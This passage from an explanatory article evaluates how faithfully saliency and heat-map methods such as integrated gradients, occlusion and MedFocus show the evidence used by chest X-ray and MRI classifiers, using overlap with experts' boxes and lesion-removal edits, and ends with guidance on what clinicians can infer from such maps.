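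A method called Gradient-weighted Attention highlighted practically the entire image and also reached 26%. It covered at least 99.9% of the experts' boxes on every dataset, but most of what it highlighted lay outside them. The better-known methods therefore did about as well as highlighting the whole X-ray would.

Overlap is more meaningful here than in most studies, because the edits have shown that something inside the box matters to the answer. It is still an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because a box can cover both lungs while the answer depends on one small shadow, and a map that highlighted only that shadow would get a low overlap score. Highlights outside the box are harder to justify, since repainting everything outside it left the answer at "yes". With the standard cut-off, only 37% of the area highlighted by integrated gradients was inside the boxes, compared with 45% for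 occlusion. The boxes fill about 26% of the average image, so about 26% of a random highlight would fall inside them. The maps contain some information about the evidence, but much less than a clinician would need.

Xiong and colleagues propose MedFocus, which blacks out one named part of the anatomy at a time, such as the left lung or the heart, and reports the part whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. Its overlap was 38%, the highest of any method tested. Some of this lead may come from the set-up, since MedFocus takes its list of anatomical parts from one of the three datasets, the one on which it did best. On the dataset with the smallest boxes, its overlap was 15%. A separate control is more convincing, because blacking out the part MedFocus chose left the original answer with an average probability of 0.22, compared with 0.57 after blacking out an equal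 area elsewhere.

*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), which presents another X-ray editor, notes that neither an intervention such as an edit nor overlap with an annotation is enough to prove clinical correctness.

### What a clinician can infer

A heat map can highlight a lesion because the model used the lesion, because the mapping method outlines whatever stands out in the picture, or because a network learned to produce such maps. In the last case, the highlight is even weaker evidence that the model used the lesion, since training would have rewarded it whether or not the network needed the lesion. The map can still point a clinician to tissue that deserves a closer look, but the clinician then has to judge the tissue and shouldn't count the map as independent support for that judgment.

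A map that highlights an area outside the lesion is not a reliable sign of a wrong diagnosis either. With ordinary training, the network gave the correct label for at least 87% of the pituitary slices while the map's brightest pixel was outside the tumour. A clinician who rejected every diagnosis with such a map would have rejected mostly correct ones. The network may have needed the surrounding tissue to correct for noise, as with the suppressors, or the coarse grid may have shifted the highlight. The labels may also have been correct only because of the choice of slices, in which case the same network could fail on scans from ordinary practice. A reader can't tell from the map which explanation is right, but can use it to choose what to edit.

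| | Removing the lesion changes the output | Removing the lesion changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Map on the lesion** | The model uses the lesion, possibly along with other things | The map is misleading, or other evidence is enough by itself |
| **Map off the lesion** | The map has missed evidence | The model probably relies on something else, and the highlighted area is the next thing to remove |

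All four readings assume that the edit really removed the lesion and didn't introduce anything strange.

A clinician with one patient and a heat map usually can't run these tests, but the developer can run them on thousands of scans before the software reaches a hospital. The developer can then publish how often removing the lesion from the image changed the diagnosis. That figure would be more useful than the heat map for deciding how far to rely on the software.
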